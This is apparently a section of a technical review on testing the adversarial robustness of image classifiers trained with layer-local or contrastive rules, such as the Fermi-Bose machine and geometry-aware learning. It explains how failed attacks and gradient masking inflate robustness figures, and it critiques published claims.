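In convolutional networks, however, Mono-Forward can need more memory than backpropagation. A classifier for 100 classes that takes a $32\times32$ map with 64 channels as input has 6.6 million weights, while a typical convolution between two such maps has about 37,000. Averaging each channel over the image first reduces the classifier to 6,400 weights. A pairwise loss needs no classifier, so the number of weights does not depend on the number of classes.

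Extra width works against saving memory. The last layer of Mansur and Zylberberg's widest network has 302 million weights. With the Adam optimiser, which stores two more numbers per weight, that layer's weights, gradients and optimiser state alone take up about 4.8 GB.

If locality matters most, the choice of objective depends on how strict it has to be. CLAPP suits a setting that allows no backward error signal, even within a layer. If each layer can compute its own gradient and labels are available, cross-entropy at each layer is far more accurate than the goodness methods and needs only one pass per image. A supervised pairwise loss is just as local, but without a classification term it is likely to lower clean accuracy by several more points.

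## Testing robustness and detecting attacks that fail

Unlike clean accuracy, robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as on the network and the test images. If PGD leaves 80% of the images correctly classified, either the network withstands changes of the size tested or PGD missed changes that would fool it, and the accuracy alone doesn't show which. A failed attack is a particular concern for networks trained without ordinary backpropagation, because their training code can also give the attack wrong gradients.

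The following procedure guards against this.

1. Fix the threat model: the norm, the budget, the pixel scale and what the attacker knows.
2. Join the finished layers and the readout into one function from pixels to class scores, and make sure that gradients pass through all of it.
3. Run PGD with at least a hundred steps and several random restarts, until extra steps no longer lower the accuracy.
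4. Run AutoAttack.
5. If the network uses random numbers when it classifies, average each gradient over many random draws.
6. Add attacks that only query the network, and transfer attacks.
7. Design an adaptive attack, which targets the particular defence. For a local contrastive network, it should act on distances in the hidden layers.
8. Count an image as robust only if every one of these attacks failed on it.

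### The pixel scale and a simple check

Ren and colleagues scale pixels from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1, so the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 becomes 16/255. A tester who forgets to convert it will run the attack at half the intended strength.

The pixel scale also provides a quick check on any attack. Once the budget reaches half the pixel range, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic network then gives them all the same label, so its true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most 10%. If the accuracy measured under an attack with this budget is above 10%, the attack has failed.

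### Gradients through the whole network

Code for local training stops gradients between layers. If a tester leaves these stops in place, the gradient of the output loss with respect to the pixels is zero. FGSM then returns the original image, PGD adds only the random noise of its starting point, and the network appears almost perfectly robust however large the allowed perturbation. Gradients also can't reach the pixels if the tester runs the trained layers with gradient computation switched off or starts from their stored outputs. Freezing the weights is harmless, because gradients still pass through frozen layers.

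A tester can catch incorrect gradients by moving an image a tiny distance in a random direction and comparing the measured change in the loss with the change calculated from the gradient. This also catches gradients that are wrong but not zero, which are harder to notice. Several reports of robustness in networks trained without exact backpropagation rely on such gradients.

The clearest case is feedback alignment. Backpropagation carries the error signal down from layer $l+1$ to layer $l$ through the transpose of the forward weights, $W_{l+1}^\top$. Many neuroscientists consider this implausible in a brain, where the forward and backward connections are physically separate. Feedback alignment uses a fixed random matrix $B_{l+1}$ instead:

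$$\delta_l = \phi'_l \odot (B_{l+1}\,\delta_{l+1}),$$

where $\delta_l$ is the error signal at layer $l$. The network can still learn, because the forward weights gradually adapt to the random feedback.

Akrout (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*, attacked small convolutional networks with FGSM and two multi-step variants. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was 98% with feedback alignment and 0.03% with backpropagation, and Akrout concluded that feedback alignment provides actual robustness. But the attacks on the feedback-alignment network computed pixel gradients with its random feedback matrices instead of its real weights. If those gradients are unrelated to the true ones, the attack is no better than random noise, which was 28 times weaker than a chosen perturbation in the linear MNIST example.

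The results show that the attack failed. Accuracy stayed around 97% even with a budget of 1, which is enough to make every image identical on either common pixel scale. Adversarial examples made on the backpropagation network did fool the feedback-alignment network. According to Akrout's abstract, the gap narrows on CIFAR-10 but remains significant, particularly for perturbations smaller than 1/2, which is about 16 times the standard budget.

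The idea that this family of methods makes networks robust has persisted. *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms* (2021) lists robustness among their known benefits, and more recent work has reported it for a method related to feedback alignment.

### Sign-symmetry and a test that exposes the problem

Sign-symmetry is a compromise between backpropagation and feedback alignment. Its backward pass uses weights with the same signs as the forward weights but with constant or random sizes. Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi (2025), in *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners*, used sign-symmetry to fine-tune networks that others had trained on ImageNet with backpropagation. Under FGSM and five-step PGD, these networks were up to 72 percentage points more accurate than networks fine-tuned with backpropagation.

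The advantage disappeared when Berriche and colleagues used two attacks that rely only on the predicted label, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. Under HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, for example, an 18-layer residual network had 15.6% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and between 12.5% and 18.7% with three kinds of sign-symmetry. Berriche and colleagues attribute the robustness to the approximate gradients, which make attacks harder. But an attacker who has the weights can compute the exact gradient.

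The individual figures are also very noisy. Nearly all the classification accuracies are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that they come from a single batch of 32 images, although the paper describes tests on 5,000. With 32 images, each image changes the accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and the standard error can be as high as 9 points. Testing on 1,000 images would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points or less.

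### Locally trained spiking networks

*Toward Spiking Neural Network Local Learning Modules Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Lin and Sengupta, 2025) came closer to testing layer-local learning. Its main experiments used spiking networks, whose units send pulses over a series of time steps instead of continuous values. The paper compared backpropagation with three other methods. In the most local one, each layer learns from the error of its own fixed random readout, a rule much like the classification term in geometry-aware learning.

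Attacks that used each method's own training gradients did less damage to the networks trained without backpropagation. To find out why, Lin and Sengupta replaced the true weights in the backward pass with random matrices, one layer at a time. FGSM became weaker with each additional layer replaced, up to four. In the most local method, the gradient at the pixels contained information only about the first layer's weights.

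Lin and Sengupta then built what they call a hybrid attack. It copies the trained weights into a second network with the same structure, computes gradients there by ordinary backpropagation, and uses the resulting images against the original network. This did more damage than the earlier attacks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. For an ordinary non-spiking network, the copy computes exactly the same function as the original, so the hybrid attack is the correct white-box attack, although Lin and Sengupta present it as a transfer attack. Anyone testing a local contrastive network should start with it.

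These experiments do not show how robust local learning is. PGD took only three steps of 0.07 each, and on CIFAR-10 a single step was larger than the largest budget tested. The experiments also measured damage relative to clean accuracy, which favours less accurate networks. The non-spiking CIFAR-10 networks had clean accuracies of 74.4% with backpropagation and 64.6% with the most local method. If both fell to 20%, the backpropagation network would have lost 73% of its accuracy and the local one 69%, so the local network would look more robust even though both would classify the same share of attacked images correctly.

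### Running PGD for long enough

Even with correct gradients, PGD can stop too early. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although nearly all the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks. The original test of one defence used 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. Tramèr and colleagues note that repeating an attack from new starting points can often lower accuracy by 10% or more.

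More steps do not always help, because the step size matters too. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that with a fixed step size the loss often levels off after a few steps, below the value a better search reaches. A tester should try several step sizes and plot the loss. If the loss jumps up and down, or depends heavily on the starting point, the attack has not converged.

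### When the gradient rounds to zero

PGD can also fail because of rounding. Take an image whose correct class scores 120 points above the only other class. The network gives the wrong class a probability of

$$p=\frac{e^{-120}}{1+e^{-120}}\approx 7.7\times10^{-53}.$$

If $z_1$ is the score of the correct class and $z_2$ the score of the other, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels is

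$$\nabla_x L = p\,\nabla_x(z_2-z_1).$$

Neural networks usually run in single precision, where the smallest positive number is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$. The computer therefore rounds $p$ to zero, and every entry of the gradient becomes zero. PGD stays where it started, regardless of the budget or the number of steps.

The image may still be easy to attack. Suppose it has 784 pixels and, throughout the budget, changing any pixel by 1 moves the gap between the scores by 2. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction then reduces the gap by $784\times2\times0.1=156.8$, from 120 to −36.8. An attack that maximises $z_2-z_1$ finds this change in one step, because its gradient does not contain the factor $p$. Dividing all the scores by 100 also works, because it reduces the gap to 1.2 and raises $p$ to 0.23 without changing any classification.

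Smaller gaps cause a less obvious error. In single precision, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17. The part of the gradient that lowers the correct class's score then disappears, leaving only the part that raises the wrong class's score.

Large gaps can easily occur in a local contrastive network. Suppose the last hidden layer has 1,000 units with activations of typical size 0.5. If the readout weights for two classes differ by only 0.24 per unit, always in the direction that favours the correct class, the gap is $1000\times0.5\times0.24=120$. The better the hidden layers separate the classes, the longer the readout can reduce its loss just by enlarging its weights.

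The loss function an attack uses can greatly change the measured robustness. On one CIFAR-10 network with 93.5% clean accuracy, Croce and Hein's attack reduced accuracy to 89.5% with a cross-entropy loss and to 0% with a loss based on differences between scores.

Changing the output loss does not help if the gradient vanishes inside the network. In single precision, the hyperbolic tangent rounds to exactly 1 for inputs above about 9, and its computed slope is then 0. Setting the target distance too high in a Fermi-Bose layer pushes its units towards such large inputs. In geometry-aware learning, layer normalisation makes them rare. The share of exact zeros in the gradient at each layer shows where the gradient vanishes.

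If a layer has no useful gradient, an attack can use an approximation introduced in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). The attack runs the network normally in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it replaces that layer's function with a similar one that has a usable slope. For a saturated tanh, this could be a flatter curve. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.

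### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to tune an attack to each new network. It combines four attacks, all with fixed settings.

- APGD with cross-entropy is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set intervals, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, and continues from the best point so far.
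- APGD with a score-ratio loss runs the same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat and uses the gradients of the scores.
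- The Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the network.

The basic form of the score-ratio loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 130, 10 and 0 it equals $-120/130=-0.92$, and dividing all three scores by 100 leaves it unchanged. It becomes positive when the network misclassifies the image. The loss needs at least three classes, and the version in AutoAttack needs four because it also uses the fourth-highest score. Ren and colleagues' network for telling zeros from ones has only two, so a tester would have to use the plain difference between the scores.

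AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of the networks, and the drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

The four attacks in AutoAttack compensate for one another's weaknesses. On the network where it performed worst, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did. The largest such gap was 70 points for the Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for APGD with the score-ratio loss. A test that uses only APGD with cross-entropy therefore lacks most of AutoAttack's protection against gradient masking.

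### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They listed five warning signs of it.

- FGSM does more damage than PGD. Many small steps should find at least as much as one large step, so PGD has probably become stuck.
- Query-only attacks do more damage than gradient attacks, although they use less information.
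- Accuracy does not fall to zero when the budget is unlimited. If it stays above chance, the attack is clearly failing.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Accuracy hardly falls as the budget grows.

Feedback alignment on MNIST showed the third and fifth signs, and sign-symmetry showed the second. The second sign takes some judgement to interpret on MNIST, because the Square Attack did the most damage, or tied for the most, on all nine MNIST networks in Croce and Hein's tests. On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, the Square Attack left 88.6% accuracy and the two APGD attacks left 90.6%. A 2-point gap is weak evidence of masking, but a gap of 50 points would be strong evidence.

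A network can also pass these checks and still have almost no robustness. The most relevant example is the defence that Mustafa, Khan and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They trained a 110-layer residual network end to end, with extra losses at three depths that draw each image's features towards a learned centre for its class and away from the other centres. Local contrastive learning has much the same aim.

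Without adversarial training, Mustafa and colleagues' network kept 27.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.03, compared with 0.01% for an ordinary network. They argued that gradient masking did not cause this robustness. PGD was a stronger attack than FGSM, which left 67.7% accuracy. The white-box attacks were stronger than transfer attacks, which used adversarial examples made on another network and left at least 76.4%. Accuracy also fell to zero as the budget grew.

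Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on a network trained with this defence. The network had a clean accuracy of 89.2% and a reported robust accuracy of 32.3%, which AutoAttack reduced to 0.28%. APGD with cross-entropy alone reduced it to 8.2%, so much of the apparent robustness came from stopping PGD too early. The Square Attack left 33.9%, slightly more than the reported figure, so even this comparison did not show the second warning sign.

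Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not cover every case of masking. A network that shows any of them should be tested with a better attack, but the absence of all five does not establish robustness. Mustafa and colleagues' defence is also relevant to local contrastive learning, because it shows that separating classes at several depths can produce plausible results under short PGD runs but almost no robustness under AutoAttack.

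### Random networks and the multi-resolution ensemble

Some defences add random noise to the image or the network each time they classify. The gradient from one draw of the noise may then be useless for the next. The standard solution, which Athalye and colleagues call expectation over transformation, is to average over many draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[L_r(x)]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_x L_{r_i}(x),$$

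where $r_i$ is the $i$th random draw. AutoAttack has a version for random networks that averages 20 gradients at each step. Fermi-Bose and geometry-aware networks classify without randomness, so they need this only if the builder adds noise at test time.

The multi-resolution ensemble shows that even this version of AutoAttack can miss most adversarial examples. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) stacked four copies of each image at different resolutions, added noise and small random shifts, and trained a network on the stack. They then attached linear readouts to many of its layers and combined the readouts' scores with a rule called CrossMax. This rule rescales the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then takes the third-highest score for each class. An attack can't succeed by fooling just one layer, and the layer that determines the result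 keeps changing during the attack.

Without adversarial training, a combination of three such ensembles scored 71.9% on CIFAR-10 under the random version of AutoAttack, close to the best adversarially trained networks. The test used 128 images, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. A single ensemble scored 53.1%.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, including Tramèr and Carlini, trained single ensembles with the public code and strengthened the attack step by step. The table shows the percentage accuracy remaining on 100 test images with a budget of 8/255.

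| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Using a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of two adaptive attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The largest single improvement to Zhang and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average. They made adversarial examples against this smoother copy of the network and used them on the original. This is a transfer attack between two networks with the same weights, much like Lin and Sengupta's hybrid attack. It would also suit a local contrastive network that combines several layers' predictions by a vote or another rule whose output changes abruptly.

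Zhang and colleagues did not test the combination of three ensembles that scored 71.9%, because neither the trained networks nor their training code was public. Their result shows that the method provides far less robustness than its AutoAttack scores indicate, but does not establish how robust the largest version is. They also point out that the network's gradients look meaningful to people. Attacks that start from a blank image produce recognisable features of the target class, which many researchers had taken as a sign of robustness.

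An earlier version of the attack, by four of the same researchers, had reported accuracy close to zero, but it contained an error. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that it ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change grew by about 8/255 per round and could reach 160/255, more than half the pixel range. An attacker can erase the image completely with a change that large, so success at that size doesn't show that the defense is weak.

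Zhang and colleagues corrected the error. They recommend saving the attacked images and evaluating them with a separate script. The script should check that no pixel in an image differs from the original by more than the budget, then classify the image with the unmodified network.

In a preliminary test with correctly bounded attacks, Fort measured more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the ensemble. Fort also argues that some successful attacks on the ensemble should not count as failures, because they change what people see in the image. At a lecture, the audience mostly took an attacked house for a road and an attacked sea for mountains, as the network did. But the demonstration used only two images, and the audience chose from a short list of labels. Some of the adversarial examples that Zhang and colleagues found had no such visible meaning.

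### Planting adversarial examples

Zhang and colleagues also used a test of the attack itself. The tester discards the network's final layer and trains a new one so that every test image has a nearby image with a different label. Every test image therefore has an adversarial example, and any failure to find one is due to a weakness in the attack. The evaluation that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had used found only 60% of these adversarial examples.

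This test is convenient for local contrastive networks because their readout is already separate from the hidden layers, so the tester can train a new readout and leave the hidden layers unchanged. If attacks through the new readout rarely succeed, that would suggest that gradients are vanishing or misleading somewhere below it. A high success rate is less conclusive, since the new readout may have smaller weights than the original and so avoid the rounding problem.

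### Query-only and transfer attacks

Query-only attacks do not use the network's gradients, so saturated units and blocked backward passes do not stop them. The Square Attack needs the class scores, while the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump need only the predicted label. Tramèr and colleagues report that even label-only attacks can match gradient attacks if run to convergence, which may take many queries.

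The k-winners-take-all defence shows why it matters to detect failed attacks. In each layer, it keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which activations are kept, so the loss jumps between flat pieces and its local slope is a poor guide to how it will change over a larger step. Its designers had reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained version.

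Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of each image to find the overall direction of the slope. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. For a version without adversarial training, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0%. On an adversarially trained network with the same defence, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.5%. Its FAB component found no adversarial examples, while the Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 20.4%. Query-only attacks can therefore expose masking that some gradient attacks miss, but an adaptive attack may still reduce accuracy considerably further.

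Transfer attacks are usually weaker. Two networks with the same structure but different starting weights can represent images quite differently, so an adversarial example for one may not fool the other. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. These attacks can therefore rarely disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%, and high accuracy against them is weak evidence of robustness.

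The exception is an attack on a near-copy of the network, as in the hybrid attack and the attack without CrossMax. For a local contrastive network, the tester could copy the trained weights, replace each tanh with a flatter function, attack the copy, and try the resulting examples on the original network. An end-to-end network trained on the same images is less similar to the original, but adding it as a second source of examples takes little extra work.

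### Attacking the hidden-layer distances

An adaptive attack should target whatever makes the defence work, which in a local contrastive network is the distance between classes in the hidden layers. An attack that maximises the Fermi-Bose training loss can fail at the first step, because the loss can have almost no gradient in a well-trained layer. If the layer has packed a class tightly, the image already lies near the centre of its class, where the gradient of the attraction term is close to zero. If the other classes are farther away than the target distance, the repulsion term has no gradient either.

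A better objective compares the distance to the correct class with the distance to one particular wrong class. Let $h$ be the attacked image's representation in some layer, $\mu_y$ the mean of its own class and $\mu_c$ the mean of class $c$. The attack maximises

$$\|h-\mu_y\|^2-\|h-\mu_c\|^2.$$

The terms in $\|h\|^2$ cancel, so the gradient with respect to $h$ is $2(\mu_c-\mu_y)$ for every $h$. It does not shrink when the class is compact or when the other class is far away. Backpropagation through the lower layers then converts this direction into pixel changes. The attack bypasses the readout, so large gaps between the final scores cannot make its gradient vanish, although saturated units in lower layers still can.

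The attacker can also aim at a real image instead of a class mean. Tramèr and colleagues chose an image from another class and searched for a small change that would give the attacked image the same representation. They matched the final class scores when attacking one defence that tries to detect adversarial examples. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the defence detected at most 17% of the attacked images. After they added the defence's random noise to the search, the defence detected none. In a local contrastive network, matching a hidden layer should be especially effective if it is possible, because any readout that classifies the target image correctly will give the attacked image the same label.

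The tester should run this attack separately on every hidden layer and for every wrong class. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiments with an ordinary 152-layer network on CIFAR-10, attacks on the final output barely affected readouts on the early and middle layers, which still mostly predicted the original class. But when they attacked a readout on one of these layers directly, its accuracy fell to zero.

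An attack on hidden distances can move a layer's representation to the wrong class without changing the network's final label, for example if a linear readout divides the space differently from the class means. The tester should therefore judge success by the final label. If only the representation has changed class, the next step is to continue the attack from the perturbed image with a loss on the final scores.

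## What direct tests of local contrastive networks found

The only published attacks on local contrastive networks trained without adversarial examples appear to come from the group that designed them. Xie and colleagues tested the Fermi-Bose machine, and Ren and colleagues tested geometry-aware learning. Both used small, fully connected networks and compared them with a fully connected network trained end to end by backpropagation.

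| | Fermi-Bose machine | Geometry-aware learning |
|---|---|---|
| Images | MNIST | MNIST; CIFAR-10 in greyscale at 28 × 28 |
| Training images | 1,000 | 60,000; 50,000 |
| Test images | 4,000 | 10,000 in each set |
| Layer sizes | 784-1000-10 | 784-1000-1000-1000-10 |
| Independent runs | 5 | 10 |
| Gradient attack | FGSM | FGSM |
| Random perturbation | Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise |

Both groups plot accuracy as curves and give no tables, so the figures are the only source for clean accuracy and for robust accuracy at each budget. The text is enough to compare networks but not to give exact percentages.

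### The Fermi-Bose machine on MNIST

In *Fermi-Bose Machine*, Xie and colleagues' main experimental result is that a suitable target distance makes their network much less vulnerable to FGSM than an ordinary perceptron. This result depends on the choice of target distance, so it does not hold for local contrastive learning in general. They trained the network on only a sixtieth of the MNIST training set. They tested it on 4,000 images, which is enough for broad comparisons because the standard error of an accuracy is at most 0.8 percentage points.

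In the single-unit theory, the target that gives the best clean accuracy also gives the best robustness, because both accuracies depend only on how well the weights line up with the difference between the classes. But clean accuracy is a poor guide to how much robustness can still be gained. In the earlier example, improving the alignment from 0.8 to 1 raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and robust accuracy by 11.5 points. Someone who tunes the target on clean accuracy alone might stop when the clean curve looks flat, while the robust curve is still rising.

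The MNIST experiment also varied the target distance, but it can't show whether the theory's answer holds for a real network. A larger target pushes the hidden units towards the flat ends of the hyperbolic tangent, where the gradients that FGSM uses can be misleading. Suppose two hidden units both support the correct class. The first has an output of 0 and a readout weight of 0.1, and the second has an output of 0.99 and a readout weight of 1. The slope of the tanh is 1 for the first unit and 0.02 for the second, so the first contributes 0.1 to the gradient and the second only 0.02.

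If a pixel pushes the two units in opposite directions with equal strength, FGSM changes that pixel to lower the first unit's output. This reduces the score of the correct class by at most 0.1, whereas flipping the second unit would reduce it by almost 2. PGD can fail in the same way from the same starting point, because each step saturates the second unit further. Starting elsewhere within the perturbation budget, or searching without gradients, might find the better direction.

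Accuracy under FGSM could therefore rise with the target distance for two reasons. The larger target may have turned the weights in a better direction, as the theory predicts, or it may have saturated more units and weakened the attack. Repeating the sweep with a query-only attack would help separate the two.

### A yardstick for small MNIST networks

The Fermi-Bose experiment did not include an adversarially trained network for comparison. Ismalej and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how such a network might have performed, since they also trained fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST digits. Their networks were smaller, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and none used local learning. The table shows their average accuracy in per cent over three runs, on 1,000 test images with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Each adversarially trained network learned from FGSM examples at the budget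 in its row.

| Budget | Ordinary training, under FGSM | FGSM training, clean | FGSM training, under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 85.5 | 90.0 | 86.9 |
| 4/255 | 80.6 | 90.7 | 85.1 |
| 8/255 | 66.1 | 90.9 | 80.4 |
| 16/255 | 29.6 | 90.7 | 72.1 |
| 32/255 | 3.8 | 85.9 | 53.3 |

A single FGSM step at 32/255 removed nearly all of the ordinary network's 89.3% clean accuracy. If a Fermi-Bose network keeps most of its accuracy under the same attack, it clearly differs from an ordinary one, even if a better attack would break it too.

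Ren and colleagues object to adversarial training because it lowers clean accuracy, especially on complex datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the table, however, it lowered the clean accuracy of these small MNIST networks only at the largest budget. At the other budgets, clean accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training. MNIST is therefore poorly suited to showing that local contrastive learning avoids the usual trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy, because at moderate budgets there may be hardly any trade-off.

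### Geometry-aware learning on two digits

Ren and colleagues used their small network for telling zeros from ones, with a target ratio of 1.1, to check a theory of what the hidden layer learns. Like the analysis of the Fermi-Bose machine, the theory gives weights with a low loss a higher probability. It then integrates over the weights, which leaves a distribution over the inputs that each hidden unit receives from the $P$ training images. Before the loss has any influence, these inputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance

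$$C_{\mu\nu}=\frac{x_\mu^\top x_\nu}{\lambda N_0},$$

where $x_\mu$ and $x_\nu$ are two training images, $N_0$ is the number of pixels and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Images with similar pixels therefore tend to produce similar hidden inputs, and the loss has to pull them apart if they belong to different classes.

Ren and colleagues drew samples from this distribution with Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise. They compared the results with the same kind of noisy training on actual weights. Clean test error fell as the training set grew, and the ratio of between-class to within-class distance agreed with the theory. The comparison did not include predicted robust accuracy.

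This experiment's evidence on attacks is a two-dimensional map of the hidden layer. After an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.15, the map still shows separate clusters, but the boundary between them becomes crowded. The map was made with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together but can badly distort larger distances. The map also doesn't show how many images crossed the boundary.

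The attack was also fairly mild. If the pixels run from −1 to 1, as in the main experiments, a budget of 0.15 equals 0.075 on a 0-to-1 scale. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 on MNIST, four times as much. Zeros and ones are also among the easiest digits to tell apart.

This small two-digit network is trained with a penalty on large weights, which limits sensitivity to directions absent from the data. The larger networks may lack this safeguard, since the loss that Ren and colleagues give for them contains no such penalty. Robustness in the small network would therefore not necessarily carry over to the larger ones, even if the hidden layers had the same geometry.

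### Geometry-aware learning on ten classes

Ren and colleagues report that geometry-aware learning, with three hidden layers and the full datasets, reached a clean accuracy similar to that of backpropagation. This is an easy standard to meet on CIFAR-10, because fully connected networks do poorly on it however they are trained. The comparable backpropagation network in Gong and colleagues' tests, with two hidden layers, reached only 58.4% with full-colour images, and converting images to greyscale removes useful information.

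Under FGSM, every network's accuracy fell as the allowed perturbation grew, but it fell more slowly for readouts on the deeper hidden layers of the geometry-aware network. Ren and colleagues conclude that the network trained with backpropagation is not robust. They do not name the dataset behind these curves in the caption or the accompanying text, so readers have to infer it from the clean accuracy at which the curves start.

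Robustness may really improve with depth, because each layer may discard some of the perturbation. It may also only appear to improve, because an FGSM attack on a deeper readout must backpropagate its gradient through more layers of tanh units. The improvement is unlikely to come from attacking only the network's final output, since the early readouts should then have looked the most robust, as they did in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiments with an ordinary network.

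Robust accuracy on the reduced CIFAR-10 images is not comparable with published results on the full images, even at the same nominal attack budget. A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 values, while the original has 3,072. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a change of $\ell_2$ length 0.88 in the reduced image and 1.74 in the original. The attacker has about a quarter as many values to change in the reduced image, so fewer small changes can add up.

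### Robustness against clean accuracy

Ren and colleagues also took the 25 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with the highest clean accuracy, attacked the resulting networks, and plotted robustness against clean accuracy for each hidden layer. They regard these plots as evidence that the method balances the two well.

Their measure of robustness is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. This gives one number per network but doesn't show how accuracy changes with budget. Suppose one network's accuracy starts at 60% and falls in a straight line to zero at a budget of 0.2, while another's starts at 40% and falls in a straight line to zero at 0.3. The area under each curve is 0.06. At a budget of 0.05 the first network is more accurate, with 45% against 33%, but at 0.2 its accuracy is zero and the second's is still 13%.

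The area also includes the clean accuracy, because every curve starts there. If two networks lose the same fraction of their accuracy at each budget, the one with the higher clean accuracy has the larger area, so some positive relation between the two measures is expected by construction. Dividing the area by the clean accuracy would remove this effect but would favour less accurate networks.

The choice of settings is a bigger problem for anyone looking for the best target. Ren and colleagues kept only the 25 with the highest clean accuracy, which left out any setting that loses a few points on clean images but gains a lot under attack. The plots can therefore show whether the most accurate networks differ in robustness, but not whether the most accurate setting is also the most robust, or how much clean accuracy a builder would have to give up for more robustness.

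A second comparison concerns the principal components of the hidden representations. Among the smaller components, the variance fell more slowly after backpropagation than after geometry-aware learning, and Ren and colleagues take this slow decline as the reason why backpropagation gives a fragile network. They also calculated the entropy of the variance,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the total variance that lies along component $i$. Equal variance along 100 components would give an entropy of 4.6, and variance along a single one would give 0. In the geometry-aware network, the entropy fell from layer to layer, so the variation became concentrated in fewer directions.

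The difference between the two networks is real, but it is weak evidence about the cause because the comparison covers only two training methods, which differ in many other ways. The pattern persisted in wider networks. It also depends partly on the images, since it changed when Ren and colleagues destroyed their spatial structure while keeping their statistics the same.

### Random noise

Both groups also added Gaussian noise to the test images. Ren and colleagues again found that accuracy fell more slowly in the deeper layers. Noise does not depend on gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain this result. It suggests that the deeper layers are less sensitive to an average perturbation. But Szegedy and colleagues showed on MNIST that a network can withstand heavy noise and still be easy to attack.

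Ren and colleagues use $\varepsilon$ for the strength of both FGSM and noise, which makes the two sets of curves look more alike than they are. If $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise, the two perturbations have about the same length at equal $\varepsilon$, but only FGSM's direction is chosen to increase the loss. High accuracy under noise is useful, for example with a poor camera, but it is weak evidence of how much further accuracy would fall under a stronger attack than FGSM.

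### Later versions and replications

Xie and colleagues posted their paper in April 2024 and revised it that July. A journal version followed in 2025 under a new title, *Local-contrastive-learning machine with both generalization and adversarial robustness*. They promised to release their code when the paper was formally published.

The main extension, geometry-aware learning, comes from the same group. Ren and colleagues first posted it in September 2025 and updated it in July 2026, and their code is public. They report tests on other datasets and architectures in a supplement, along with a comparison with adversarial training. The July 2026 paper gives no figures from these tests, and it has a placeholder where the supplement's address should be.

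As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of either method, and no one appears to have published an AutoAttack result for either on full-colour CIFAR-10 or a larger dataset. These gaps matter more for a claim about robustness than for one about clean accuracy, because most of the defences that later failed did so when someone other than their designers attacked them.

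### What the missing tests leave open

The table compares the tests in the two main papers with the procedure in the previous section.

| Test | Fermi-Bose machine | Geometry-aware learning |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | Yes | Yes |
| Many-step attack | No | No |
| Random restarts | No | No |
| AutoAttack | No | No |
| Query-only attack | No | No |
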